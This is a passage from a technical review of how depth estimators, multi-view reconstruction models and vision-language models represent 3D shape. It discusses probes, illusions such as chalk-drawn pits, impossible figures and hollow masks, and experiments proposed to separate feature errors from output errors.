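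Slopes taken from a depth probe are also much noisier than its distances. Ripples of 1 centimetre either way, repeating every 20 centimetres on a wall 5 metres away, change distances by at most 0.2% but tilt the surface by up to 17 degrees. Wu and colleagues found that all widely used depth scores are very insensitive to bumps of this kind, and propose an additional score based on relative surface normals. For the chalk pit, comparing average slopes over the whole apparent floor and the whole apparent wall would be safer than comparing single pixels.

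Some models output both depth and surface normals, so comparing the two doesn't require probes. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* describes Vision Banana, an image generator that outperforms specialised models at estimating metric depth and surface normals. High scores on both tasks make large contradictions between the outputs unlikely in ordinary scenes, but we can't tell from these scores whether the two outputs would show the same wrong shape for an illusion.

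### Other crops and other viewpoints

If two crops show the same surface, a model that represents one definite shape should give that surface the same relief in both, up to scale and shift. Many models failed a related test on the 3D-Mirage illusions, but the crops in that test also removed useful surroundings. *Depth Estimators Are Implicit Neural Fields for 3D Scene Geometry Inpainting* (2026) reports a similar problem without illusions. When researchers ran a pretrained depth estimator on overlapping windows of satellite images, the results did not fit together, partly because the estimator could not recover a plausible scale. Fitting a separate scale and shift to each window might fix the scale, but it would not remove the false structures that the estimator added.

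El Banani and colleagues tested agreement between viewpoints without a probe. They matched patches in one photograph to the patches with the most similar features in another, then checked whether each pair showed the same point on the surface. Most models did well across small changes in viewpoint but badly across large ones. On objects, Stable Diffusion and SAM fell from among the best models to the worst as the change grew, while DINOv2 and the classifier DeiT III declined less. Stable Diffusion tended to confuse one chair leg with another, apparently because it matched the type of part and its position in the picture. The researchers conclude that such features are "view-consistent, not 3D consistent".

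A model could fail this test and still represent one definite shape for each photograph. When a camera moves, its distance to the chair leg changes, so features that encode distance have to change too. El Banani and colleagues suggest that the models may have a separate description for each view. That is a less convincing explanation for the failures they saw when the view only rotated in the picture plane, because this rotation leaves every depth the same.

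A more informative test would read a shape from each photograph and compare the shapes in one coordinate system. *ESC* (2026) does something close to this with depth estimates from Depth Anything 3. Researchers projected the estimated surfaces from one photograph of a real scene into another, and then edited the second photograph to move some objects. Projecting forwards showed that objects were missing from their old places, and projecting backwards showed a stool in its new place. The depth estimates were noisy, so small mismatches mean little.

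A second view from the side would make the chalk drawing of the pit look stretched. If the model's output then switched from pit to pavement, the cause could be the change in evidence, as with a crop, rather than an incoherent shape.

### Several outputs from one network

VGGT, the multi-view reconstruction model, outputs cameras, depth maps and point maps. *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT* (2026) points out that these outputs are redundant, since depth and camera together determine the points. For example, if the focal length is 1,000 pixels, a pixel 100 columns to the right of the image centre and 400 rows below it, with a depth of 3.75 metres, must correspond to a point 0.375 metres to the right of the camera's axis and 1.5 metres below it. If the point map instead puts that point 2 metres below the axis at a depth of 5 metres, the two outputs disagree about whether it lies on the pavement,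 as the depth map implies, or in the pit.

The two routes differ in practice. On scenes from the ETH3D dataset, *VGGT* (2025) found that points calculated from the depth and camera outputs were more accurate than the point map, even though the developers trained all three outputs together. This difference in average accuracy doesn't show how far apart the two sets of points are, or whether they diverge more when the model is wrong.

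A contradiction between outputs could also arise after the features are computed, if one decoder distorts a shape that another preserves. *Diversity-aware View Partitioning for Scalable VGGT* (2026) explains that VGGT computes the camera from one special vector per photograph and the depth and point maps from the patch vectors, with a separate decoder for each output. The successor model in *VGGT-Ω* (2026) has a depth decoder but no point decoder. It calculates the points from the depth and camera, so the points cannot contradict them.

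Srinivasan and Nordström (2026), in *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, looked for internal signs that VGGT's camera positions are wrong. They used 903 difficult pairs of photographs, such as an aerial and a ground view of the same gate, in which people had marked matching points. Like Bratulić and colleagues, they measured how far these points were from the lines implied by VGGT's own cameras. They counted a pair as a failure if the median distance was more than 50 pixels, and 35% of pairs failed.

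They then trained a linear probe to predict failure from the average features of the two photographs. Given one failed pair and one successful pair at random, the probe ranked them correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 79.7% for VGGT's own confidence in its point map and 77.7% for a classifier that received all of VGGT's outputs. The test pairs came from categories that were not in the probe's training data, and with shuffled labels the probe did no better than chance.

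The probe's success suggests that many of these errors leave some trace of a conflict in VGGT's features. If the features usually specified a coherent but wrong arrangement, they should look much like the features for a correct one, and the probe should do poorly. In the last layers, the features of the two photographs also became less similar when the cameras were wrong, and this similarity alone ranked pairs correctly 83.7% of the time.

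The probe may instead detect pairs that are hard to match, regardless of what VGGT infers from them. Features from the layers that process each photograph separately gave at most 65%, so the probe isn't simply detecting difficult photographs. The score rose from 69% to 93% within four blocks, partway through the layers that combine the two photographs. In a second model, π³, a trained probe reached 91.7%, but using the similarity between the photographs to predict error never scored above 69%, so an obvious disagreement between views is not a general sign of error.

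One of the probe's misses is a better candidate for a coherent error. On an image pair with an extreme difference in zoom, VGGT's median error was 115 pixels, but its confidence was higher than on 92% of the pairs, and the probe estimated only a 17% chance of failure.

### Figures that are consistent only in parts

Each corner of the Penrose triangle looks like two square bars joined at a right angle, but the three corners cannot belong to one closed object. According to *The six blinds and the elephant* (2023), Oscar Reutersvärd introduced the figure in 1934, and Lionel and Roger Penrose independently came up with it in 1956.

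Suppose the three bars are each 30 centimetres long and perpendicular to one another, and all make the same angle with the viewer's line of sight. A path along the bars gets 30/√3 = 17.3 centimetres farther from the viewer with each bar. After three bars, it is back at its starting point in the picture but 52 centimetres behind it in space.

The slopes are consistent on every bar and at every corner, so checking small loops would not reveal the problem. Only a loop through all three bars fails to close, and because it surrounds an opening, it is not the sum of small loops on the surface.

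A depth map cannot contain this contradiction. Its depth differences sum to zero around any closed loop, so it must put a break or a bend somewhere. A real object can also have such a break, as when three bars joined in an open chain look like the closed triangle from one spot. A field of normals can describe the impossible version. *Representing and Modeling Inconsistent, Impossible, and Incoherent Shapes and Scenes* (2023) represents such scenes with fields of slopes that no depth map could produce.

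This suggests a test for depth models. If the slopes from a surface-normal probe add up to 52 centimetres around the triangle, the features represent the parts but don't fit them together into a consistent whole. If the normals show a bend or break where the depth map does, the model probably represents one physically possible object.

There seem to be no published tests of depth models or VGGT-type models on impossible figures. In *A failure to learn object shape geometry*, Heinke, Wachman and colleagues (2021) tested older convolutional image classifiers. They trained six designs, each with and without pretraining on ImageNet, to sort line drawings of 40 possible objects from 40 impossible variants. The best network correctly classified 67.7% of the drawings held back from training, while people classified 86.7% correctly. The impossible drawings had more empty background, which the networks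 could have used to identify them. When the researchers reduced that difference, the networks scored between 46% and 55%, close to guessing.

Heinke and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that these networks do not compute representations of object geometry. The networks trained on rotated and resized versions of only 64 drawings. With the adjusted backgrounds, none got more than 64% right even on the training drawings, so they had barely learned the task. A network that interpreted every drawing as some possible object would also fail, even though it represented definite shapes.

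The IllusionVQA benchmark (2024) tests vision-language models on impossible objects, but a model that names a famous figure may only be recalling it. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) gave such models ordinary pictures that resemble famous illusions, including circles that really do differ in size. Many models still identified them as illusions. A fair test would therefore include a possible triangle that looks almost the same as the impossible triangle.

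People don't detect impossibility at once either. In *Evidence for similar early but not late representation*, participants judged the location of two markers on possible and impossible objects. Their accuracy was about the same for both kinds of object when they saw them briefly, and differed only with longer viewing.

### Is one coherent shape too much to ask?

Human judgements of distance may not fit a single layout. In *A Demonstration of ‘Broken’ Visual Space* (Svarverud, Gilson and Glennerster, 2012), people in a virtual brick room judged which of two squares, shown one after the other, was closer. In half of the trials, the whole room grew to four times its size between the first square and the second, and nobody noticed.

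The researchers used two steps to find how far away a square D in the large room had to be to match a square A in the small room. People matched an intermediate square first with A and then with D. The intermediate square was either B, in the middle of the room, or C, near a wall. If each square had one perceived distance, B and C would give the same distance for D. In all 13 comparisons, D was farther away when people used C than when they used B, by about 30% on average.

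Svarverud and colleagues explain this as a change in how people weigh cues. Near a wall, people rely more on where a square is relative to the room, which stays the same when everything grows. In the middle of the room, they rely more on cues to physical distance, such as the angle between the two eyes' lines of sight. Weights from an earlier experiment predicted a difference of about 37%, not far from the 30% observed.

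The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people assign each square a distance when they see it and then compare the two distances. But people might still see one coherent layout at each moment and compare squares seen at different moments in some other way.

*The cost of aiming for the best answers* describes a single view in which what people see contradicts ordinary geometry. On a ceiling of square tiles, fluorescent tubes run along the diagonals of some tiles. People see the tiles as square and aligned but don't see the tubes as parallel. A coherent space with different rules might explain some such effects. *The extent of visual space inferred from perspective angles* argues that a visual space with perspective built into it accounts for several illusions of slant. Other human errors look coherent throughout, such as the hollow-face illusion, which *Minimal theory of 3D vision*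 describes as an apparent inversion of the whole visual space.

Vision can work well without one consistent layout, so demanding perfect agreement from a model would be arbitrary. A more reasonable standard is how closely the same readings agree on real objects. If a model's depth and normal probes differ by 10 centimetres on a real pit, there is no reason to expect closer agreement on a drawing of one.

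### A proposed experiment on the chalk pit

A proposed experiment would use three kinds of picture, all taken from the same camera position: chalk drawings of pits of various depths, real pits with the same outlines, and scrambled drawings. The artist would make each scrambled drawing by dividing an original into squares and redrawing them in random order, which keeps the dark areas and short lines but removes the illusion of a pit. Yao and colleagues found that illusions mislead many kinds of depth model, so the pit drawings should produce enough errors to study.

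The researcher chooses the layer in advance and trains a depth probe and a surface-normal probe on different photographs of ordinary scenes, using the controls described earlier. Training several copies of each probe would show how much copies of the same probe differ.

For a pit with a level floor and a vertical back wall, the depth probe predicts what the normal probe should find. Depth on the floor is proportional to 1/v, and the wall is as far away as the far edge at row 300. The foot of the wall must therefore be at row

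v = 500 × D(500)/D(300)

where D(500) and D(300) are the depths at the near and far edges of the drawing, measured just inside it. Depths of 4.00 and 5.00 metres put the foot at row 400, and depths of 3.80 and 5.00 metres put it at row 380. An error in overall scale cancels out. The normals should turn from "up" to "towards the camera" at the predicted row. With patches 16 pixels high, a normal probe can locate the turn to within about one patch, which corresponds to 8 centimetres of pit depth.

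The possible states of the features would then give different results for a half-metre pit. The last column is for the edit that moves the features halfway from "pit" to "level".

| What the features carry | Depth probe | Normal probe | Overlapping crops | Depth output after the halfway edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level pavement, which reaches the output | 3.00 m at row 500 | Up everywhere | Pavement in every crop | Stays level |
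| One pit | 4.00 m at row 500, wall at 5.00 m | Turns at row 400 | Same pit in every crop | Foot of the wall moves to row 350 |
| Level pavement, but the output shows a pit | 3.00 m at row 500 | Up everywhere | Pavement in every crop | Still shows a pit |
| Pavement and pit as alternatives | One of the two, or an average such as 3.40 m at row 500 | One of the two, or a partial turn at row 400 | Pavement in some, pit in others | Switches suddenly from pit to pavement |
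| Separate cues | A hollow wherever the drawing is dark | Up everywhere, or a turn at the wrong row | Shapes that no scale and shift can reconcile | Parts of the hollow change separately |

Comparing the probes can also reveal that what looks like a tidy, shallow basin in the depth map is an average. If the pavement has a probability of 0.6, the average depth at row 500 is 3.40 metres, which puts the foot of the wall at row 340, but the averaged normals begin to turn at row 400.

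The real pits are again a check on the probes. If the probes detect a similar hollow in the scrambled drawing, dark patches and short lines are enough to produce that result.

If a model represents one coherent shape, that shape should also predict which surfaces are hidden from view. The occlusion task of Danier and colleagues could test this. If a researcher marks the apparent floor as the object, a probe should find it partly hidden by the near rim if the model represents a pit, and fully visible if it represents a pavement. Their vanishing-point task would not help, because lines on a level floor and on a level pavement converge towards the same horizon.

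Shading gives another prediction. If the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon behind the photographer, a wall facing the camera receives 1.73 times as much light as the floor. Suppose the wall and floor look equally bright in the drawing. If the features specify a matte pit, a probe for reflectance should find that the wall's reflectance is 58% of the floor's, whereas the two should be equal if the features specify a flat pavement.

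A model that uses each cue separately might still pass some of these tests, because a good drawing contains many cues that all fit the same pit. This would be less likely with a drawing of a trench that crosses the whole picture, because the trench has no side walls and the artist can change its depth by moving a single line. Moving the foot of the back wall from row 400 to row 380 makes the trench 40 centimetres deep instead of 50. If the model represents the trench as one shape, its predicted distance from the camera at row 500 should fall from 4.00 to 3.80 metres, even though nothing within 100 rows of that point has changed.

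## Can the internal geometry be right when the answer is wrong?

In the chalk example, a depth model would have an output failure if it output a pit even though its features represented level pavement. A vision-language model would have one if it answered "a hole" even though its visual features represented the drawing as level with the ground.

To demonstrate an output failure, a researcher trains a probe on ordinary scenes and then keeps its layer and weights fixed. The researcher runs the model on new questions and applies the probe to the ones the model gets wrong and, for comparison, to similar ones it gets right. If each question has two possible answers, a probe that finds nothing useful will be right on about half of the model's mistakes. A much higher score suggests an output failure. A score well below half suggests that the features carry the wrong geometry too, as they would in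 a coherent error.

Predicting that a model's answer is wrong does not show that its internal geometry is right. Srinivasan and Nordström's probe could often detect when VGGT had misplaced its cameras, but it did not recover the correct positions.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 two-choice questions correctly and a probe gets 85 right. If the probe's 15 errors all fall among the model's 30 wrong answers, the probe is right on 15 of those 30, no better than guessing. If its errors all fall on questions the model got right, the probe is right on all 30 questions the model got wrong.

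The averages do set a minimum. If the probe is right on a share p of the questions and the model on a share a, the share of the model's wrong answers on which the probe is right is at least

(p − a)/(1 − a)

In the example, this is 0.15/0.30, or 50%. To learn more, the researcher has to compare the two question by question.

### Which of two objects is closer?

Zou and Marttinen built scenes in which an image cue points to the wrong object, for instance because the closer object is higher in the picture. Accuracy dropped sharply in all five families of vision-language models they tested. In 500 rendered scenes with misleading height, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 42.8% of the questions correctly, worse than guessing. The probe, trained only on scenes where height and size did not predict depth, was right on 99.0%. The probe made 5 errors and the model made 286, so the probe was right on at least 281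 of the questions the model got wrong.

Their photographs give a much weaker guarantee. When height was misleading, the model was right on 108 of 144 pairs of objects and the probe on 119. Anywhere from none to all of the probe's 25 errors could be among the model's 36 mistakes, so the averages show only that the probe was right on 11 to 36 of those mistakes.

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared four image networks with vision-language models built on them. They left each image network's weights unchanged when they connected it to a language model, so the written answers and the readout started from the same features. For the readout, they trained a depth decoder on NYUv2 and compared the average depth inside two marked boxes. If both scores cover the same questions, the same formula applies:

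| Features | Images | Readout right | Answer right | Mistakes with a right readout, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Rendered, misleading height | 99.0% | 42.8% | 98% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Photographs, misleading height | 82.6% | 75.0% | 31% |
| DINOv2 | Depth-order benchmark | 88.7% | 65.3% | 67% |
| ImageNet classifier | Depth-order benchmark | 87.0% | 64.0% | 64% |
| CLIP | Depth-order benchmark | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61% |
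| SigLIP | Depth-order benchmark | 84.0% | 66.3% | 53% |

When Fu and colleagues replaced the picture with a blank one, the model built on DINOv2 still got 59.7% right, so the real picture added less than six points. The models in this comparison are small and old, but Zou and Marttinen's results from October 2026 show that newer models can have the same problem.

The comparison may be unfair, because the probes were trained on depth labels while the language models had to infer from the wording what to compare. *DepthLM* (2026) finds that vision-language models can estimate depth in metres accurately after ordinary training on written answers. It attributes their earlier difficulty to identifying which pixel a question refers to and to differences between cameras. A preference for certain words could also add errors. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs*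 (2026) finds that most of the models it tested favoured the answer "near", although near and far were equally common.

Fu and colleagues partly addressed this objection by training different parts of the model on 5,000 examples of each task, with the same number of adjustable weights each time. On most tasks, training the language model helped more than training the image network or the link between them. Learning a better prompt helped only slightly. They found that the visual information remained readable in most of the language model's layers. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) reports a similar result for another model, in which depth was easiest to read in the final layers. The difficulty therefore seems to lie more in using the visual features than in preserving them.

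Zou and Marttinen tested whether the depth order they read with a probe could change the model's answer. They used the probe to identify the closer object in each picture, then shifted that object's features along the probe's depth direction and the other object's features the opposite way. Accuracy on pictures with misleading height rose from 42.8% to 71.4%, while shifts in random directions had almost no effect. Giving the model a separately predicted depth map raised accuracy only to 51.8%, and telling it not to rely on size or height lowered accuracy to 36.0%.

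However, the shift was as long as an average feature vector, so the result shows that the later layers can respond to a strong depth signal, but not that they use the signal at its normal strength. In Gemma-4-12B, a probe was also 99% accurate at one layer, but the edit raised answer accuracy only from 34.0% to 37.6%. On photographs, the edit made Gemma's answers slightly worse.

Representing which of two objects is closer is also far from representing a shape. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* scores individual values and complete answers separately, which is useful because the two accuracies can differ widely. If five independent values are each right 90% of the time, all five are right only 59% of the time.

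### Finger angles and slanted surfaces

Measurements on a continuous scale demand more than a choice between two objects. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?*, used photographs of hands and measured the average bend of each of the five fingers. Linear probes learned from 6,400 photographs and were tested on 1,600 others. These are the average errors in degrees for two vision-language models:

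| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Written answer, no examples | 39.3 | – |
| Written answer, three examples | 20.0 | – |
| Written answer after light fine-tuning | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Probe on frozen features | 7.3 | 6.6 |

Qwen's written answers had 2.7 times the error of a probe on Qwen itself. Shkolnikov describes a 3.3-fold gap, but that figure uses the 6.1-degree error of a probe on a different network, SigLIP 2.

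Even the 12.7-degree gap in error between Qwen's best written answers and the probe mostly reflects a failure to account for typical finger angles. The angles have a standard deviation of 4.9 degrees for the thumb and 13 to 16 degrees for the other fingers. If they are roughly normally distributed, always giving each finger's average angle, regardless of the picture, would produce an error of about 10 degrees. Qwen's written answers had about twice that error, so learning the averages alone could close about 10 degrees of the gap.

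Fine-tuning Qwen on 2,000 photographs with low-rank adaptation, the method used to repair Depth Anything V2, taught it more than the average angles. Its written answers then explained 30% of the variation in the angles, compared with 44% for its probe. Shkolnikov concludes that the geometry was already in the features and that fine-tuning taught the model to express it. But fine-tuning changes the model, so it could also have improved how the model computes the angles. The study also reports only average results. A more direct test would check the probe's error on the photographs with the worst written answers.

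*Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pictures with nearly every cue except texture removed. The pictures show two flat surfaces that meet in a fold, covered with random dots. The models had to estimate the slant, which ranged from about 10 to 75 degrees. Most answers fell on a few values, such as 0 or 45 degrees. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave only three different answers to 400 pictures, one of them 208 times.

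Linear probes on the visual features entering the language model explained 83% of the variation in slant for Qwen and 89% for two other models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the features encode slant continuously and that the language model fails to express it.

These percentages are weaker evidence of a continuous slant than they appear. They are compatible with the reported errors only if the slant is signed, such as positive for a ridge and negative for a valley. A readout that used only the direction of the fold, and always gave the average slant for that direction, would then explain about 93% of the variation, with an error of about 10 degrees. The three probes had errors of 10.2 to 14.5 degrees, so none was more accurate than this readout.

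Another of the study's probes provides better evidence. It explained 99% of the variation in "optical slant", an unsigned quantity that the texture gradient indicates directly. The features contain a finely graded measurement, but it is closer to an image cue than to the shape of the fold. To get the physical slant, the model must combine optical slant with the direction of the fold and the width of the view.

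Fine-tuning reduced the error in Qwen's written answers from 48.3 to 4.7 degrees, well below the lowest error possible from knowing only the direction of the fold. The fine-tuned model can therefore express degrees of slant, although some clustering remained. As with the finger angles, this does not show that the original features already contained the answer in a usable form.

### Objects that a classifier misnames

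The evidence for image classifiers is more limited. Shkolnikov probed two networks trained only to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The probes explained 38% and 41% of the variation in finger angles, compared with about 55% for the best networks, although the training labels gave no information about how far a finger bends. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, features from an ImageNet classifier gave the right depth order 87% of the time. These results show that a classifier can encode geometry that its labels don't describe. However, neither study examined photographs that the classifier had misclassified, so the results don't show whether the geometry is correct when the label is wrong.

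A suitable test would use objects that are likely to be mislabelled because of an unusual pose or a misleading texture. Suppose a classifier calls a mug "orange" because its finish looks like orange peel. The two objects have different surface normals. An upright mug is a cylinder, so when it is seen from straight in front, the normals down its centre line all point towards the camera. On a sphere, the normal halfway between the centre and the top edge points 30 degrees upwards.

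The researcher would train a surface-normal probe on ordinary objects, then apply it to the misnamed mug and to the same mug with a plain glaze, which the model labels correctly. If the probe's output describes a cylinder in both cases, the model represents the shape correctly even when it mislabels the mug. If the output describes a sphere only under the orange finish, the texture has changed the shape represented in the features as well as the label.

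Researchers would need to test several layers, because depth is harder to read from a classifier's last layer than from earlier ones. The network might represent the cylinder in its middle layers and lose it before computing the label. Finding the cylinder in a middle layer would not show that the label depends on shape, which only an intervention on the features could test.

### Seeing or remembering?

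A vision-language model may also answer wrongly because it recognises a famous picture and recalls the usual explanation. This would explain the results of Ullman's test with ordinary lookalikes of famous illusions, such as arrows whose shafts really do differ in length. In December 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini misidentified most of the ten lookalikes as illusions, and nearly all of them when the question began "In the following visual illusion". They also misidentified some of the plain control pictures as illusions.

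A right answer to the original illusion is weak evidence of perception. A model that has learned "the two lines are the same length" as the standard answer will be right about the classic figure but wrong when someone changes the length of one line.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a larger test, VI-Probe, in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* It covers 27 illusions of size, brightness and orientation, so it does not test 3D shape directly. They altered each classic figure by graded amounts so that the correct answer changes. They also made controls without the misleading surroundings, such as the rings of circles in the Ebbinghaus illusion. They asked each question in two opposite forms ("same?" and "different?") and counted the pair as correct only if both answers were right.

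The table shows results for six of the 15 models, all from 2025. The last column is the change in accuracy between classic and altered illusions, divided by the corresponding change for the controls.

| Model | Classic illusion | Altered illusion | Classic control | Altered control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 20.9% | 92.1% | 50.2% | 1.30 |
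| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.2% | 17.8% | 91.7% | 23.8% | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% | 0.13 |

GPT-5 recognised about half of the changes in the controls but almost none when the famous surroundings were present. Sun and colleagues call this "memory override". They think perception and memory compete in Claude Opus 4.1, and the Qwen models are limited mainly by their vision, since they often missed the changes even in the controls.

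The accuracies clearly show the difference between GPT-5 and the Qwen models, but the ratio is a poor guide to causes. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a low ratio because it was already wrong about most of the classic illusions, so its accuracy could not fall much further. Claude Haiku 4.5 also has a low ratio, but because it did slightly better on the altered illusions, and the ratio doesn't show the direction of the change.

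Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. GPT-5's accuracy on the size illusions then rose by 64 points for the altered figures and fell by 84 points for the classic ones. They take the rise as a sign that GPT-5 can detect the differences when it stops relying on memory. But GPT-5 would show the same pattern if the instruction only changed its default answer from "same" to "different".

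More recent models do better on simple comparisons. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026 on 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. When asked for the physical fact, such as which line is actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. It also detected real differences of 10% in at least 99% of trials. However, Watanabe included those differences only in drawings without the misleading surroundings, so the results do not show whether Sonnet would pass Ullman's test or recognise the altered illusions in VI-Probe.

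Models also still rely on recall. When Watanabe removed the part of the Kanizsa figure that makes people see a triangle, the models still reported one in 90% to 100% of trials. They also reported movement or shimmering in two patterns after Watanabe had removed its cause. According to summaries of their reasoning in a preliminary check, the models named the illusion and its typical answer before responding.

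The wording of the question also matters. When Watanabe told Sonnet that two lines were equal and then asked which looked longer, it usually still chose the line that looks longer to people. That is a reasonable answer to a question about appearance, though it would be wrong as a measurement. A test for wrong outputs should therefore ask explicitly what is physically true.

None of these illusion tests examined whether the models' features carried the right sizes when the answers were wrong. GPT-5's mistakes could come from recall or from surroundings that distort the sizes in its features. With an open model, a researcher could train a probe to compare the sizes of plain circles, then apply it to altered Ebbinghaus figures whose central circles differ in size but which the model calls equal. If the probe still detects the difference, the features contain size information that the model's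 answer doesn't reflect, but if it also reads the circles as equal, the error is already in the features.

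## Do models misjudge depth as people do, and what would that show?

People misjudge depth in systematic ways too. When they look into the hollow back of a face mask, they usually see an ordinary face with its nose pointing towards them. They see it even with both eyes open, although the difference between the two eyes' views indicates a hollow. To tell whether a depth model that made the same mistake represents the same false face, we would need to know why people make the mistake and which other mistakes come with it.

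### Why a hollow mask looks like a face

Rogers and Hughes (2023), in *The turn of the dice*, compare two explanations of why people see a hollow face as convex. The psychologist Richard Gregory argued that people have seen convex faces all their lives, so the visual system treats a hollow face as very unlikely. Hill and Bruce proposed that vision favours convex shapes of any kind, because the world contains more convex objects than concave ones.

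Each explanation has some support. People are less likely to see a hollow face as convex when it is upside down, which a general bias toward convexity would not explain. But most hollow moulds of other objects also look convex, even when the objects are unfamiliar, so knowledge of faces can't fully explain the illusion. *Perception Is All You Need* (2026), a paper on making robots appear to look at people, cites an experiment that compared hollow faces with scenes painted in reverse perspective. Turning them upside down weakened the illusion only for the faces. The most likely explanation is a general convexity bias that familiarity with faces strengthens.

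The artist Patrick Hughes, who co-wrote *The turn of the dice*, invented reverse perspective. He builds truncated pyramids that stick out from the wall and paints a street on their sides, with its far end on the part nearest the viewer. In one work, the near end of a row of buildings looks about four times as large as the far end. People see a street running into the distance until they come within about 50 to 100 centimetres, where binocular evidence allows them to see the true shape. The painted perspective determines the apparent depth. A preference for convex shapes can't explain the illusion, because the pyramid protrudes but seems to recede.

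Hughes's Hollow Dice, which are concave but look like ordinary dice, are closer to the mask. Most people have to come within about 50 centimetres to see that the dice are hollow with one eye closed, or within roughly 100 to 150 centimetres with both eyes open. They have to come closer still to see that a face is hollow. Faces also have fewer sharp contours for the two eyes to compare, which could explain the difference without Gregory's account.

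### Why the false face seems to turn

As a viewer walks past a hollow mask, the face seems to turn and follow them. Suppose the nose is a dent 5 centimetres deep and the viewer moves 10 degrees to the right around the mask. The tip is farther away than the rim, so in the viewer's image it shifts right relative to the rim by about 5 × sin 10°, or 0.9 centimetres.

If a convex face turned 10 degrees to keep facing the viewer, its nose would not shift. To make the nose shift 0.9 centimetres to the right, the face would have to turn another 10 degrees. So a viewer who sees a convex face should see it turn by 20 degrees, twice as far as the viewer has moved. Rogers and Hughes derive the same doubling for small movements, and people report a turn in the predicted direction.

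This is good evidence that people see a specific false shape and don't merely recognise a face. Masks on walls don't normally turn, and recognising a face gives people no reason to see it turn. The false motion follows from the false depth. However, the reports describe only the direction of the turn, so we can tell which way the relief appears to go but not how deep it looks.

The dice provide more evidence about shape. Suppose a hollow die is an open box 10 centimetres wide and deep, with its rim 2 metres from the viewer and its floor 2.1 metres away. If the viewer reverses the depth, the floor becomes the front of a solid die at 2 metres and the rim becomes its back at 2.1 metres. To fit the same image, the front must be 10 × 2.0/2.1 = 9.5 centimetres wide and the back 10 × 2.1/2.0 = 10.5 centimetres. The viewer should therefore see a block that widens towards the back.

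Rogers and Hughes found that regular hollow dice look distorted when people see them as solid. When Hughes built the hollow dice with a 10% perspective distortion, so that the sides spread apart towards the back, they looked like regular solid dice.

Still, people's false shapes may fit together only in parts. In Hughes's *Monographs*, one large stack of books and two smaller ones all seem to stick out. As the viewer moves, the large stack seems to turn one way and the small ones the other. The motion of each stack fits its apparent relief, but the stacks no longer form one rigid scene. (The expanding virtual room in an earlier section showed a similar lack of unity in judgements of distance.)

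A researcher could adapt the turning test for a metric depth model by photographing a hollow mask from several directions. If the model outputs one convex face throughout, that face should turn by 20 degrees for every 10 degrees the camera moves. If the nose sticks out in every depth map but the rest of the face doesn't turn with it, separate cues explain the output better.

### A network that works backwards from a picture to a face

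Yildirim, Belledonne and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient inverse graphics in biological face processing*, tested a network on a version of the hollow-face illusion. They started with a graphics program that draws a face from 404 numbers: 200 for its shape, 200 for its colouring, and four for the direction of the light and the pose of the head. The shape and colouring numbers describe how the face differs from an average face, based on laser scans of 200 people. The network was trained on 200,000 rendered pictures to do the reverse, taking a picture and outputting the 404 numbers.

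For the illusion test, the researchers rendered faces at nine levels of relief, from normal (1) through flat (0) to completely hollow (−1). The light always came from 75 degrees above. For comparison, they rendered normal faces with the light at nine heights, from 75 degrees above to 75 degrees below. People rated the height of the light on a seven-point scale and, in a separate task, how deep each face looked.

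People rated the light's direction mostly accurately for normal faces. As the relief reversed, the light seemed to move from above to below, shifting sharply around the point where the face became hollow. People also rated hollow faces as flatter than normal faces lit from the corresponding apparent direction. The network's outputs closely matched both patterns.

The bas-relief ambiguity predicts much of this by itself. If a face has c times its normal relief and a viewer assumes normal relief, the light must seem to come from a height e′, where

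tan e′ = c × tan 75°

| Actual relief (c) | Apparent height of the light on a normal face |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75° above |
| 0.5 | 62° above |
| 0.25 | 43° above |
| 0 | Straight ahead |
| −0.25 | 43° below |
| −0.5 | 62° below |
| −1 | 75° below |

More than half of the total change in the light's apparent height occurs between relief values of 0.25 and −0.25, a quarter of the full range. This calculation ignores cast shadows and small differences in paint, but it shows why any system that assumes normal faces should produce a similar curve. People and the network could therefore agree because they share that assumption and were shown the same ambiguous pictures. The faces were also single images on a screen, so people had no binocular evidence that any were hollow.

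The network was unlikely to report a hollow face because it had learned only from normal ones. Its output is always complete, like a depth map, so completeness is no evidence of definite structure. Its errors about light and depth are more interesting because they are consistent with each other. A convex face fits the picture if the light comes from below, but not if it comes from above.

But even this match could come from a simple rule, such as "a bright underside of the nose means light from below". Turning the 404 numbers back into a picture and comparing it with the original would be a stricter test, because the shape and the light together would have to reproduce the shading. Yildirim and colleagues did this for ordinary faces and found that the network matched the pictures at least as well as a search method that needs hundreds of steps. The same comparison for hollow faces would show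 whether the network's false shape accounts for the image.

### How networks trained to recognise faces compare

Yildirim and colleagues compared their network with VGG, which had learned to recognise 2,622 people from more than 2.5 million photographs. They trained VGG further on rendered pictures of 500 artificial faces, then decoded light and depth from its features. The results matched people's ratings much less closely than their own network's did, and for depth the match was barely better than chance.

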